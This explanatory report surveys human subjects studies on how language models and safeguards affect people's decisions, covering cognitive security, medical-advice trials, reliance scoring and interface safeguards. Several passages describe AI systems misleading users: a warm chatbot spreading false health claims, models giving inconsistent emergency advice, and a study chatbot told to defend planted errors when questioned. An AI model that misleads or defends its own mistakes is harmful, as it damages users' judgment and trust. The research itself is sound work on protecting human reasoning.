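# How human subjects studies measure the effects of language models, and of safeguards, on people's decisions and reasoning

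## What is cognitive security, and why must it be measured on people?

Cognitive security is people's ability to keep control of their own beliefs and actions when others, including AI systems, can influence them. The AI systems in this report are mostly large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. People ask them about a rash, a pension or an election, and then act on the reply. Researchers study how these replies affect people's judgment by running human subjects studies, in which they give volunteers tasks and record their decisions and reasoning. Many of these studies also test safeguards, which are changes to the model, the interface or the user's preparation that are meant to protect the user's judgment.

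The definition follows the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt. His post *cognitive security as an ai safety cause area* (jsteinhardt, 2026) described harms he saw already happening. Some people, including some with no history of mental illness, had developed delusions after long chatbot conversations. Scammers had used live deepfaked video to pose as the finance chief and other staff of the company Arup, and an employee wired them $25.6 million in 15 transactions. Cases like these show that harm occurs, but not how often, or whether a particular person would have become delusional without the chatbot.

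Steinhardt asked for evaluations of short-term and long-term effects on human psychology. He wanted simulations, which evaluators could run cheaply on many models, and large human subjects studies, which would establish the ground truth and measure long-term effects. Recruiting at that scale is feasible, at least for some questions. In *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, Gausen presented findings by a team at the UK's AI Security Institute from nearly 100,000 participants.

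### A disputed term

One reader replied to Steinhardt that people have never controlled their beliefs, only influenced them, as do mentors, peers, advertisers and propagandists. The reader added that much of this outside influence is healthy, since people benefit from challenging one another, and asked mainly that people know about and consent to material designed to change their minds. This seems right, since someone whom nobody could influence would never learn from others. But the objection does little to undermine measurement. Researchers can compare people under two arrangements and measure under which one they judge better for themselves, even if nobody has full control over their beliefs.

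Other definitions differ over whether there has to be an attacker. Allred, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Outcomes of Human Cognitive Security within an Integrative Modeling Framework*, note that most current efforts have a military setting and aim to protect human thinking from adversaries. Yin and Heng, who direct a task force at Stanford University, stay fairly close to that tradition in *Rethinking Cognitive Security in the Age of Generative AI*. They define cognitive security as protecting cognitive processes, such as reasoning and learning, from unauthorized access and hazardous influence. They emphasize these processes, meaning how people weigh evidence, more than the resulting beliefs. They warn that a victim may feel entirely autonomous, because an attack on reasoning also damages the faculties that would notice it. If so, researchers learn little by asking participants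 whether they feel in control, and have to observe how participants behave.

*CogSLLaM* (Mator, Johnson and colleagues, 2026), a design for a protective system from the company Leidos, treats the model itself as a potential source of threat, whether or not anyone intends harm. It sorts threats along three dimensions. An informational threat is a false or fabricated claim, a semantic threat is wording that distorts the meaning, and a stylistic threat is formatting, such as bold type or bullets, that gives a claim more weight than it deserves. In the paper's invented example, a model summarizes intelligence reports as showing a "widespread intrusion campaign" against American energy infrastructure, when the sources support only unauthorized access at two regional utilities.

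Allred and colleagues' own definition is easier to score. They define cognitive security as the degree to which people use constructive, true information over other information to reach judgments and decisions that fit the truth. ("Constructive" rules out true statements selected to mislead.) But this definition captures control less well, since a person who accepts everything from a reliable model could do well on it.

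The two definitions can lead to different judgments about DebunkBot, a chatbot that researchers at Cornell, MIT and Carnegie Mellon built to argue people out of conspiracy theories. Someone who gives up a false theory after talking to it looks more secure on Allred's definition, because they have moved toward the truth. On Steinhardt's definition, whether they are more secure depends on how the chatbot changed their mind, because pressure that can dislodge a false belief could also instill one. Data cannot settle which definition is better, but the studies mostly measure narrower things that matter on either one. The main one is decision quality, which is how good a person's final choice is by a standard that the researchers fixed before the study, usually accuracy or payoff.

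### The parts of a trial

Researchers tested DebunkBot in a randomized trial, the kind of human subjects study that gives the firmest evidence about causes. According to New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories*, they studied 1,514 American adults across two experiments, one just after the attempt on Donald Trump's life in July 2024 and one shortly after the killing of Charlie Kirk in September 2025. All the participants held conspiratorial beliefs about the event. The researchers randomly assigned them to three groups. One group discussed their theory with DebunkBot for at least five rounds, another read a fact sheet with 15 sourced items, and the third chatted with the AI about whether cats or dogs make better companions.

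Each of these groups is an arm of the trial. The cats-and-dogs arm is the control group, which does not receive the treatment being tested and so gives researchers an estimate of what would have happened without it. People may lose confidence in a theory because a few days have passed, or because a researcher made them spell it out. Both of these also affect the control group, so any additional change in the DebunkBot arm must come from the debunking.

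That inference depends on random assignment, which makes the arms similar on average in age, politics, stubbornness and every other trait, including those nobody thought to measure. Comparing the DebunkBot arm with the control group tests whether the conversation works at all, while comparing it with the fact-sheet arm tests whether conversation adds anything to the facts alone.

### Three kinds of safeguard

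Some safeguards change a model's training, standing instructions or manner. For example, *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) tested models chosen to approximate ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, with and without a short instruction on handling a patient's entry to care.

A chatbot's manner can also affect whether people believe it. McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, reports an experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar on whether a conversational chatbot makes people more likely to believe false information. According to Digital Trends' *AI chatbots can mislead you, but a simple habit can help*, 477 people used a mock health assistant that gave them false information, including that ginger could outperform chemotherapy. Some used a warm version that made small talk and remembered details, and others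 used a flat, impersonal one. Those who used the warm version trusted the false answers more, which makes a plainer tone a candidate safeguard.

The same experiment tested a button for checking the chatbot's claims against evidence. Having the button available made almost no difference. People who clicked it came to trust the chatbot much less, but only half of those given the button clicked it when the choice was free. People who choose to check may also be warier to begin with, so comparing clickers with non-clickers loses the protection of random assignment. It is safer to compare everyone who had the button with everyone who did not, and that comparison suggests the button has little effect.

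The remaining kind of safeguard prepares the user. Yin and Heng describe a school curriculum on cognitive threats and healthy media habits, which their task force is piloting with the Center for Innovation in Education. They report no results yet.

The boundary between model and interface is partly a design choice. Mator and colleagues propose that their system correct some false claims before the user sees them, but only flag loaded wording on screen so that the user can judge it. They have not yet tested which works better, and they call for human subjects research to compare such solutions. Results from one system may not carry over to another. *CIA+TA Risk Assessment for AI Reasoning Vulnerabilities* (2025) reports an experiment with 151 people in which certain mitigations made participants less susceptible to manipulation by AI. In separate tests on seven model architectures, the same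 defenses mostly helped, but could have opposite effects depending on the system's design.

### What a test of the model alone leaves out

Testing the model alone would be much cheaper than recruiting volunteers, and it might be enough if people who consult an accurate model end up with correct answers. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they do for medical questions, in a randomized trial with 1,298 adults in the UK.

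Three doctors wrote ten everyday medical scenarios and revised them until they agreed on the best course of action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who had not seen the intended answers, listed the conditions that each scenario might involve. Participants read up to two scenarios, chose a course of action and named the conditions behind their choice. Participants in three arms were given a language model to consult, a different one in each arm (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, and most used a search engine or a trusted website, usually the National Health Service's. The study collected 600 responses from each arm.

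The researchers also gave the scenarios straight to the models, and searched the participants' conversations for any mention of a relevant condition.

| Model | Named a relevant condition when tested alone | Mentioned one in conversation with a participant | Chose the right course of action when tested alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
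| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

On average, the models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. Participants using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right course of action about as often as participants with a model, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times theirs.

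The table shows where the first part of the loss occurs. In conversation, a model has only what the user types. The researchers read 30 transcripts and found that in 16 of them the opening message left out information the model needed. In seven of those 16, the user supplied more symptoms later. A doctor would have asked for the missing information, and *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* makes this its central point. It cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients, in which the diagnosis doctors reached from the referral letter and the patient's history matched the final one in 66 cases. An exam question already includes that history.

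More information is lost between the conversation and the participant's answer. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of the suggestions were correct. Participants' final lists averaged 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, only slightly better than the models' suggestions overall. The models were also inconsistent. Two users described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one got the correct advice to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

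The headline gap of 60 points probably overstates the problem somewhat. Bean and colleagues counted a list of conditions as correct if any item on it matched the doctors' list, which favours longer lists. For the course of action, which allowed only one choice, the gap is about 12 points, and for Llama 3 it is too small to distinguish from chance. The researchers preregistered the trial, filing their design and analysis plan before collecting data so that they could not pick a flattering analysis afterwards, but they added the tests of the models alone later. The comparison with the control group, which is discouraging on its own, is therefore the more reliable finding.

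The usual exams would not have predicted this result. The models' scores on 236 licensing-exam questions about the same conditions were largely uncorrelated with the scores of participants who used the models. In several cases, a model scored above 80% where participants using it scored below 20%. Replacing the participants with simulated patients did not reproduce the human results either.

The models date from 2024, and far stronger ones have since been released. Tests without users don't reliably show whether the stronger models have closed the gap. *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice* (Kopka, He and Feufel, 2026) tested 22 ChatGPT models on 45 written cases and found no overall improvement with newer models. The best accuracy was 74%. Scores also depend on how the test is worded. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured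 triage failure* (2026), five more recent models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 63.6% on exam-style prompts and 70.1% when the same cases were written like a patient's message.

People sometimes make good use of a model's ability. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians raised their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6% with a model's help, though they often replaced their own correct answer with the model's wrong one. The outcome depends on who is asking and how, and a score for the model alone doesn't measure either factor.

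Bean's participants were well enough to complete an online survey, and the illness it described was imaginary. Donner-Banzhoff, Schaefer and colleagues (2026), in *Symptom checkers*, argue that written cases are not enough to judge the accuracy of symptom-checking apps, and that researchers should recruit people in advance and have them record real symptoms as they arise at home. This is a fair criticism of using the trial to predict what patients would do, but it applies more strongly to tests that involve no people, which have been the norm. *Generative AI/LLMs for Plain Language Medical Information* reviewed 44 articles from 2023 and 2024 and found only three that involved actual patients.

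### Today's decision and tomorrow's reasoning

Bean and colleagues measured decisions that people made with a model available. They did not measure whether the same people would judge symptoms better or worse without one a year later, and that effect could easily be the opposite of the immediate one. If a system silently corrects a model's errors before the user sees them, today's decisions improve, but the user gets less practice at spotting errors and may be worse off alone. A system that offers hints instead of answers might make today's decisions somewhat less accurate but leave the user more capable afterwards. Mator and colleagues describe a trade-off of this sort, in which the faster people try to take in a model's output, the fewer chances they have to think critically for themselves.

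Help from AI can also leave a person's ability unchanged. *Efficiency Without Cognitive Change* (Benítez, Ceballos and colleagues, 2025) tested whether short-term use of AI tools strengthens core cognitive abilities or only makes the task at hand more efficient, and found only the gain in efficiency. A short exposure cannot show what years of use would do. Over longer periods, even people's own preferences can mislead, as in the studies of AI companionship that Gausen described, where participants sought more of it while enjoying it less.

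A safeguard can improve the decisions people make with a model but worsen their reasoning without it, or do the reverse. Researchers have to measure people both with and without the model to tell which has happened.

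## How is a decision scored when a person has a model's advice?

The obvious score is accuracy, the share of final answers that are correct. Accuracy matters most to the people affected by the decision, but two groups can reach the same accuracy in different ways. The 46 physicians in the previous section became more accurate with a model's help even though they often gave up a correct answer for the model's wrong one. A safeguard that prevented only those mistakes would have raised their accuracy further, while one that made them ignore the model would have prevented the same mistakes but lost the gains from its help. To tell these two effects apart, researchers need to know what each person would have answered alone.

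### Answering before and after the advice

In the usual method, two-stage answering, participants answer alone, see the advice, and then answer again. Because the researchers know the correct answer, they can sort each question into one of four cases.

| First answer | Advice | What the final answer shows |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Switching to the advice corrects the error, and rejecting it is under-reliance |
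| Right | Wrong | Keeping the first answer avoids an error, and switching is over-reliance |
| Right | Right | Nothing about reliance, because the two agree |
| Wrong | Wrong | Nothing if the two agree. If they differ, switching trades one error for another |

Over-reliance is following the model's advice when it is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting the advice when it is right. Appropriate reliance means following the advice when it is right and keeping one's own answer when the advice is wrong. Researchers measure it with two rates, one for each of the first two rows:

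- Share corrected = answers changed to the right one ÷ all cases where the first answer was wrong and the advice right
- Share kept = right answers kept ÷ all cases where the first answer was right and the advice wrong

Definitions differ a little between studies. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) includes in the second rate the cases where the person and the model give different wrong answers. In those cases, rejecting the advice counts as correct, so a participant can finish with a wrong answer and still add to the score for good reliance.

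*Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models* (Cheng, Chan and colleagues, 2026) used two-stage answering with 162 people who reported medical training or clinical experience. Participants answered questions from the US medical licensing exam, read an analysis by one of eight models, and could then revise their answers. Across 939 answers, accuracy rose from 45.7% to 57.5%. Participants corrected 36.4% of their wrong answers when the model was right, and kept 89.7% of their right answers when the model was wrong. They usually resisted bad advice but often failed to use good advice, which can't be inferred from the accuracy figures alone.

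The rate at which advice turns right decisions into wrong ones depends heavily on which decisions are counted. Cheng and colleagues' headline figure is that 2.81% of all decisions changed from right to wrong, averaged across models. The denominator includes many decisions where the participant did not start with the right answer. Among cases where the participant started out right and the model was wrong, the rate was 10.3%.

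Some switches didn't follow the advice. In 32 cases the model was wrong and the participant changed to the right answer, and in 19 the model was right and the participant changed to a wrong answer, whether or not their first answer had been right. Some people may have found a useful fact in an analysis that reached the wrong conclusion. Others may have thought again, as they might have done without a model. A control group that answers twice without advice would show how often people change their answers without a model.

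### Why less over-reliance can mean worse decisions

Suppose a person and a model disagree on 100 questions with two options each, so one of them is right on each question. Without a safeguard, the person accepts 90% of the right advice and 70% of the wrong advice. With a safeguard, such as a stern warning, the person accepts 75% of the right advice and 45% of the wrong advice. The safeguard has reduced over-reliance (accepting wrong advice) by 25 percentage points and increased under-reliance (rejecting right advice) by 15.

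Whether decisions improve depends on how often the model is right. In each sum in the table, the first number is for right advice that people accepted, and the second is for wrong advice that they rejected.

| | Model right in 80 cases | Model right in 50 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Without the safeguard | 72 + 6 = 78 correct | 45 + 15 = 60 correct |
| With the safeguard | 60 + 11 = 71 correct | 37.5 + 27.5 = 65 correct |

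With the better model, the safeguard lowers accuracy from 78% to 71%. With the worse one, it raises accuracy from 60% to 65%. The gains and losses cancel when 15 × *p* = 25 × (1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of cases the model gets right, which gives *p* = 62.5%. Above that share, the safeguard makes decisions worse even though it reduces over-reliance.

Combining the two rates into one number does not solve the problem. Bo and colleagues divide the rate of accepting helpful advice by the rate of accepting harmful advice, and treat a ratio above 1 as appropriate reliance. In the example, the ratio rises from 1.29 (90/70) to 1.67 (75/45) with either model, so researchers who reported only the ratio would count the safeguard as a success in both columns.

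The share *p* is also easy to confuse with the model's overall accuracy, but it covers only the disagreements, where the model tends to do worse. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time, a person is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. The model is right and the person wrong on 18% of all questions, and the reverse is true on 8%. The model is therefore right in only 18 of every 26 disagreements, or about 69%, which is not far above the break-even point.

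In practice, people's errors and the model's are not independent. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* points out that many laboratory studies use simulated advice, with preset levels of accuracy and of agreement with the participant, and so leave out the correlation between real systems' decisions and people's. Such a study can estimate how often people accept right and wrong advice, but the overall accuracy of their decisions depends on the mix of advice the researchers chose. The researchers can recalculate accuracy for a more realistic mix, as in the table, if they assume that people would accept right and wrong advice at the same rates. That assumption is strong, because people who notice a model failing half the time will probably trust it less.

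One kind of error can also do more harm than the other. If accepting wrong advice does three times as much harm as rejecting right advice, the break-even equation becomes 15 × *p* = 75 × (1 − *p*), and the safeguard is worth having as long as the model is right in fewer than about 83% of disagreements. A safeguard that is a nuisance when people ask for film recommendations might therefore be worthwhile when they ask about drug doses, even if it changes their behaviour in the same way.

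### Numerical answers and confidence

People rarely accept or reject a numerical estimate outright. They move part of the way towards it, and researchers measure how far with the weight of advice:

Weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)

Someone who first estimates 400, receives advice of 600 and settles on 500 gives the advice a weight of 0.5. A weight of 0 means they ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely.

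This is a measure of influence, so researchers have to report the error separately. If the true value is 450, the person in the example was off by 50 both before and after the advice. An average weight can also mislead, since 0.5 could mean that everyone moved halfway or that half the participants adopted the advice and the rest ignored it.

Turning the weight into a yes-or-no measure of reliance requires a cut-off. Bo and colleagues found reliance in 79.7% of trials when they counted any weight above 0.01, but in only 32.7% when they required more than 0.99. The formula can also give extreme weights when the first answer is close to the advice. One participant changed their answer from 600 to 4,480 after receiving advice of 544, which gives a weight of −69.3. Bo and colleagues excluded values of that size, which is sensible as long as the rule is preregistered.

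Confidence adds information that the answer alone leaves out. When a person and a model agree on the same wrong answer, two-stage answering records no change, though the person may now be much surer of a mistake. What researchers want is calibration, a match between how sure people are and how often they are right. A person is well calibrated if they are right on 80% of the answers to which they give an 80% chance. To score this, researchers group answers by stated confidence and average the gaps:

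Calibration error = sum over groups of (group's share of all answers) × |average confidence − share correct|

Suppose someone gives 50 answers at 90% confidence and gets 35 right, then gives 50 at 60% and gets 30 right. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 20 points for the first group and zero for the second, so the calibration error, which is the average gap, is 10 points.

A low calibration error doesn't guarantee that confidence is useful. Someone who reports 65% confidence in every answer and gets 65% right is perfectly calibrated, but their confidence doesn't help identify which answers need checking. The Brier score reflects both calibration and how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the average of (stated probability − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and lower is better. An answer given at 90% confidence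 scores 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong.

These formulas need probabilities, but many studies collect ratings instead. Bo and colleagues used a scale from 1 (highly uncertain) to 5 (highly certain). A rating of 4 doesn't imply that any particular share of answers should be correct, so they asked whether confidence rose more after good reliance decisions than after bad ones. In Cheng and colleagues' study, confidence rose in 35.9% of cases and fell in 5.1%. Accuracy also rose, so some of the added confidence was justified, but these percentages don't show how much.

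### How well could anyone have done?

The usual definition of appropriate reliance judges each decision by its outcome. If a person follows advice that has a 90% chance of being right and it turns out wrong, the usual scoring records over-reliance, even though the person decided well. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that this leads to contradictions. When people with an AI do worse than the AI alone, they seem to have followed it too little. Yet researchers who apply the usual definition to the same data often conclude that most of the loss came from following it too much.

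Guo and colleagues compare participants with an imaginary rational decision-maker. This decision-maker sees the question, the person's first answer and the model's advice, knows how reliable each source is in each kind of case, and picks the answer with the higher expected payoff. Its average payoff is the rational benchmark, the most anyone choosing between the two answers could expect. The rational baseline is the average payoff from always using the model's answer or always using the person's first answer, whichever is higher. The difference between the benchmark and the baseline is the most a person could expect to gain by choosing case by case.

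Guo and colleagues then split the participants' shortfall from the benchmark into two parts. Reliance loss comes from following the advice too often or too rarely overall, and discrimination loss comes from following it on the wrong questions. To separate the two, they calculate the best payoff a rational decision-maker could get while accepting advice exactly as often as the participants did. Reliance loss is the benchmark minus this payoff, and discrimination loss is this payoff minus the participants' own. They divide both losses by the difference between the benchmark and the baseline to make studies comparable.

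In the earlier example, the model was right in 80 of the 100 disagreements. Suppose an attentive person could sort these questions into 75 on which the model is always right and 25 on which it is right only five times. Following the model on the 75 and rejecting its advice on the 25 gives 95 correct answers, which is the benchmark. Always following it gives 80, which is the baseline.

| | Without the safeguard | With the safeguard |
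|---|---|---|
| Times the person accepts the advice | 86 | 69 |
| Correct answers | 78 | 71 |
| Best possible at that rate of acceptance | 88.4 | 89 |
| Reliance loss, in answers | 6.6 | 6 |
| Discrimination loss, in answers | 10.4 | 18 |

The person at first accepts advice somewhat more often than the ideal 75 times, and later somewhat less often. Reliance loss hardly changes, but discrimination gets worse because most of the advice the person newly rejects is good. A warning that applies equally to every answer is a poor remedy, but information about where the model tends to fail might help.

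Guo and colleagues found a similar split when they reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law-school admission questions with an AI about as accurate as they were. Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations had failed to help because people over-relied on the AI. Participants did follow its advice more often than was ideal, but this lowered their performance very little. Most of their loss came from misjudging which questions to follow it on.

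In a second experiment, by Lai and Tan, participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. The AI was so much better than the participants that even a rational decision-maker with the AI's advice gained little by also consulting the participants' answers. Such a study can test whether people learn to defer to the AI, but it is a poor test of whether people and AI do better together. In the third experiment reanalyzed, participants predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested. They did better when they gave a probability than when they answered yes or no, so the form of the question affected how skilled they appeared.

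The benchmark is hard to estimate when every question is a different piece of text. A rational decision-maker fitted to the exact data would know the answer to each question, which sets the benchmark too high. Guo and colleagues used this upper limit for their main results, then grouped similar questions to get a lower benchmark and reached the same conclusions. The benchmark also assumes knowledge of the model's reliability that participants may have had no chance to learn. Part of the measured loss may therefore reflect what participants were told rather than poor judgment.

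### The person, the model, and the two together

Saying that a model helps people decide can mean that they do better with it than alone, or that they also do better than the model alone. The second standard is much harder to meet. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* reviewed earlier experiments and found none in which people with an AI's help were more accurate than the AI alone. Meeting the first standard is enough to justify giving people the model, but the second matters when deciding whether a person should have the final say, at least where accuracy is the only concern.

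Researchers can easily make all three comparisons when they write the questions and know the answers. Outside the laboratory, the decision often determines which outcomes can be observed. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, gives an example from a lender he once advised. When a loan officer approved an application that an AI would have refused, the lender could see from the repayment records who was right. But when the officer refused an application that the AI would have approved, there was no loan and so no repayment record to check. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem.

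*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024; published in PNAS in 2025) shows how much researchers can learn from a randomized trial. The data cover 1,891 first arrests in Dane County, Wisconsin. In each case, a judge had to decide whether to require cash bail or release the person on a signed promise to return, with no deposit. In about half the cases, chosen at random, the judge also saw a recommendation from a risk score based on age and criminal history. The score is much simpler than a language model, but the method works for any kind of advice.

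The judge can make two errors. One is to release someone on a signature who then misses court or commits a crime, which the records show. The other is to demand bail from someone who would have behaved well without it, which nobody can observe. Ben-Michael and colleagues define the total loss as

Loss = share of wrong releases + ℓ × share of unnecessary bail

where ℓ is how bad an unnecessary bail order is compared with a wrong release.

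Randomization lets a study compare the number of errors in two arms without knowing how many people in either arm faced unnecessary bail. In a hypothetical study with 100 arrestees in each arm, the judge without the score releases 70 on a signature, of whom 14 offend and 56 behave well. With the score, the judge releases 75, of whom 15 offend and 60 behave well. Because arrestees were assigned at random, both arms should contain about the same number of people who would behave well if released. The judge with the score releases four more of these people, and so must demand unnecessary bail from about four fewer. That judge also makes one more wrong release, so the total number of errors falls by about three.

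The change in loss is 1 − 4ℓ, so in this example the score reduces the loss if an unnecessary bail order is more than a quarter as bad as a wrong release. Statistics cannot determine that weight. D'Amour notes that the two kinds of error may harm different people. In lending, for example, the lender loses money when a borrower defaults, but a mistaken refusal harms the applicant.

The AI alone is harder to score because no arm of the trial let it decide. Its recommendation is on record for every case, but the outcome is missing whenever the judge demanded bail and the AI would have released the person. Ben-Michael and colleagues therefore calculate a range, from none of these people offending if released to all of them offending. Such cases made up 9.4% of those decided without the score. If both kinds of error count equally, and only that arm is used, they could shift the difference between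 the judge's and the AI's error rates by up to 9.4 percentage points in either direction from the result based on the other cases. Combining the two arms narrows the range, and it is narrower still when the judge and the AI rarely disagree.

In the actual trial, showing the judge the recommendation did not significantly change the error rate. The score alone did worse than the judge, with or without the recommendation, at predicting missed court dates and violent crime, mainly because it would have imposed more unnecessary bail. A large language model deciding alone also did worse than the judge. These results are interim, and Ben-Michael and colleagues present them to illustrate the method.

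The method assumes that the recommendation affects the outcome only through the judge's decision. This would fail if, for example, the judge told arrestees their scores and they changed their behaviour. Wang and Baiocchi (2026) observe in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* that the method also leaves out any change in the judge over repeated use. Its definition of a correct decision is debatable too, because it counts bail as correct for anyone who would offend if released on a signature, even if they would also offend on bail. Ben-Michael and colleagues acknowledge this and explain that accounting for what each person would do under either decision would require stronger assumptions.

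### Decisions without an answer key

People ask chatbots about many decisions that have no correct answer a researcher could set beforehand, such as whether to leave a job, how to vote, or whether to move a parent into a care home. Researchers can't score these decisions for accuracy, so they have to rely on proxy measures.

The easiest measure to record is whether people changed their decisions after seeing the model's advice. In *Intricacies of human–AI interaction in dynamic decision-making for precision oncology*, evaluators adjusted their treatment decision after AI assistance in 41 of 72 lung-cancer evaluations and 34 of 72 liver-cancer evaluations. Most tests comparing the decisions as a group found no significant influence, so averages can hide many individual changes. Counting the adjusted decisions doesn't show whether they became better or worse.

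Consistency is a little closer to a measure of quality. Researchers can ask people to make the same choice twice, a week apart or in different words, and check whether their answer changes. If someone's choice of care home depends on whether the model listed it first, the choice probably doesn't express a settled preference. But a stable choice may be a bad one, and a model that gives everyone the same one-sided argument could make people very consistent. People may also change their answer for a good reason, such as learning something new during the week.

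Asking people later whether they regret a decision lets them judge it themselves, after living with the result. But regret depends on luck as well as on the quality of the decision. Someone who chose a job carefully can still be made redundant. People also never experience the option they rejected, and they often find reasons to be content with what they chose. Low regret is especially weak evidence against manipulation, because if the manipulation changed a person's standards along with their choice, they will judge the choice by the new standards.

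Researchers can also ask people for their reasons and check whether these mention the considerations that the person had earlier said were important. Cheng and colleagues collected written reasons for changed answers, though for questions that had correct answers. In 58.9% of the cases they coded, participants had deferred to the AI as an expert or reliable source, which the researchers linked to authority bias. But deferring was often sensible, because the models were right in 65.0% of trials, while participants were right in 45.7% before seeing the models' analysis. Participants also gave their reasons after learning the correct answer, so they may have explained a mistake differently from a success. Even when people give reasons before learning the answer, a fluent reason may have come from the model.

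A randomized comparison can provide firmer evidence about how much a model controls people's decisions, though not about how good those decisions are. Researchers can randomly choose which of two reasonable options the model favours. If people tend to choose whichever option it favours, the model is influencing their decisions to some extent. This doesn't show whether the influence was improper, because a good argument for either option might reasonably persuade someone who was undecided.

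### Traces of behaviour

Decisions made over a long conversation are also hard to score. A person may exchange a dozen messages with a model while writing a report, and the finished text won't show where an error got in or whether the person tried to check it. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether mouse and keyboard activity could reveal over-reliance as people work.

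The researchers recruited 77 people from two universities and had them use a chatbot for three tasks. Participants ranked 15 items by their usefulness for survival on the moon or in a desert, summarized a 700-word scientific article, and planned a trip to Copenhagen. To see whether participants would catch mistakes, the researchers planted errors in the chatbot's answers, 11 in the article task and 20 in the travel task. For those two tasks, the over-reliance score was the share of planted errors that remained in the participant's final text. For the survival task, it was how much worse participants ranked the items with the chatbot than without it.

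A browser extension recorded clicks, scrolling, typing, copying, pasting and pauses. Liu and colleagues cut these records into windows of 10 to 60 seconds, used software to group similar windows, and looked for groups whose members had unusually high or low over-reliance scores. They describe five patterns:

- In the travel task, people with high over-reliance copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs. Those with low over-reliance did so one to three times, and sometimes edited what they had pasted.
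- People with low over-reliance often spent time reading the task at the start, before turning to the chatbot.
- In the survival task, people with high over-reliance went back to the chatbot for each item they ranked. Those with low over-reliance read its answer and then finished the ranking themselves.
- In the article task, people with high over-reliance scrolled quickly and moved large blocks of text, while those with low over-reliance edited particular words and phrases.
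- Some people with high over-reliance paused for a long time, then questioned the chatbot about its answer, and accepted it anyway.

The last pattern is a reason not to treat slowness as a sign of careful thought. These participants had noticed that something might be wrong, but they checked by asking the chatbot that had made the error. Liu and colleagues had instructed the chatbot to defend its planted mistakes, so participants who challenged it received a plausible justification. If it had admitted its errors when challenged, participants who questioned it more might have over-relied on it less.

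The patterns are correlations and could have other explanations. Each task had a 15-minute limit, which could make anyone copy in a hurry. Unmotivated participants might paste more and check less, whatever they thought of the chatbot. The score used to identify over-reliance divides by all the errors planted, so someone who wrote a shorter summary or asked about fewer attractions could score well without detecting any errors. The study also labels each window of activity with the participant's score for the whole task, so the data don't show that a person was accepting an error while pasting.

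Liu and colleagues say they have too little data to build a model that predicts over-reliance. For now, these logs are more useful for explaining a result than for replacing the score. Copying a paragraph is a good decision if the paragraph is correct, but the log shows the same mouse clicks whether it is correct or not. If a safeguard reduces the number of errors people accept, the logs can help show whether they read more carefully or just used the chatbot less.

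## How is a trial that compares safeguards built?

To test whether a safeguard improves decisions, researchers give several groups the same questions and advice, add a different safeguard for each group, and compare the scores. Bo and colleagues did this with 400 US residents recruited on Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Most of their design choices also come up in larger trials.

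### One set of advice, three safeguards

Participants answered two difficult logic questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. They also estimated the number of beans in two photographed jars, one with 403 chickpeas and one with 856 jellybeans. Bo and colleagues used two-stage answering, with advice that GPT-4o had generated beforehand, and randomly assigned participants to four arms:

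- **Control:** participants saw a recommended answer and a short explanation.
- **Disclaimer:** they saw the same advice, followed by a sentence asking them to verify it and adapt it to their problem.
- **Uncertainty highlighting:** they saw the same advice, with red or pink behind the words to which the model had given a low probability as it wrote them.
- **Implicit answer:** they saw an argument for the recommended LSAT option that never named it, or a calculation for the jar with the last step missing.

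The implicit answer is an example of cognitive forcing, an interface step that makes users think before they can see or accept advice. The table shows how people responded when the advice differed from their first answer. For the jars, any movement towards the advice counts as accepting it.

| | LSAT: good advice accepted | LSAT: bad advice rejected | Jars: good advice accepted | Jars: bad advice rejected |
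|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 66% | 44% | 91% | 15% |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 56% | 91% | 22% |
| Highlighting | 52% | 62% | 93% | 23% |
| Implicit answer | 58% | 63% | 67% | 43% |

On the LSAT questions, highlighting and the implicit answer significantly reduced over-reliance. People in these arms also accepted less of the good advice, but the drops were not statistically significant. Only the disclaimer improved both rates, and only it significantly raised the ratio of good advice accepted to bad advice accepted, from 1.17 to 1.62.

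None of the safeguards, including the disclaimer, significantly improved that ratio for the jars. The implicit answer made people reject much more bad advice but also much more good advice, perhaps because many didn't bother to finish the sum. Under a stricter cut-off that counted only near-total adoption as acceptance, highlighting reduced acceptance of good advice from 47% to 30%.

Across all four arms, LSAT accuracy rose from 36.0% to 46.1% after the advice. Someone who always picked the better of the two answers would have reached 62.1%. Bean estimates were off by an average of 45.7% before the advice and 47.0% after it. No safeguard significantly changed final performance on either task. On the LSAT questions, people's confidence rose more after they handled the advice badly than after they handled it well.

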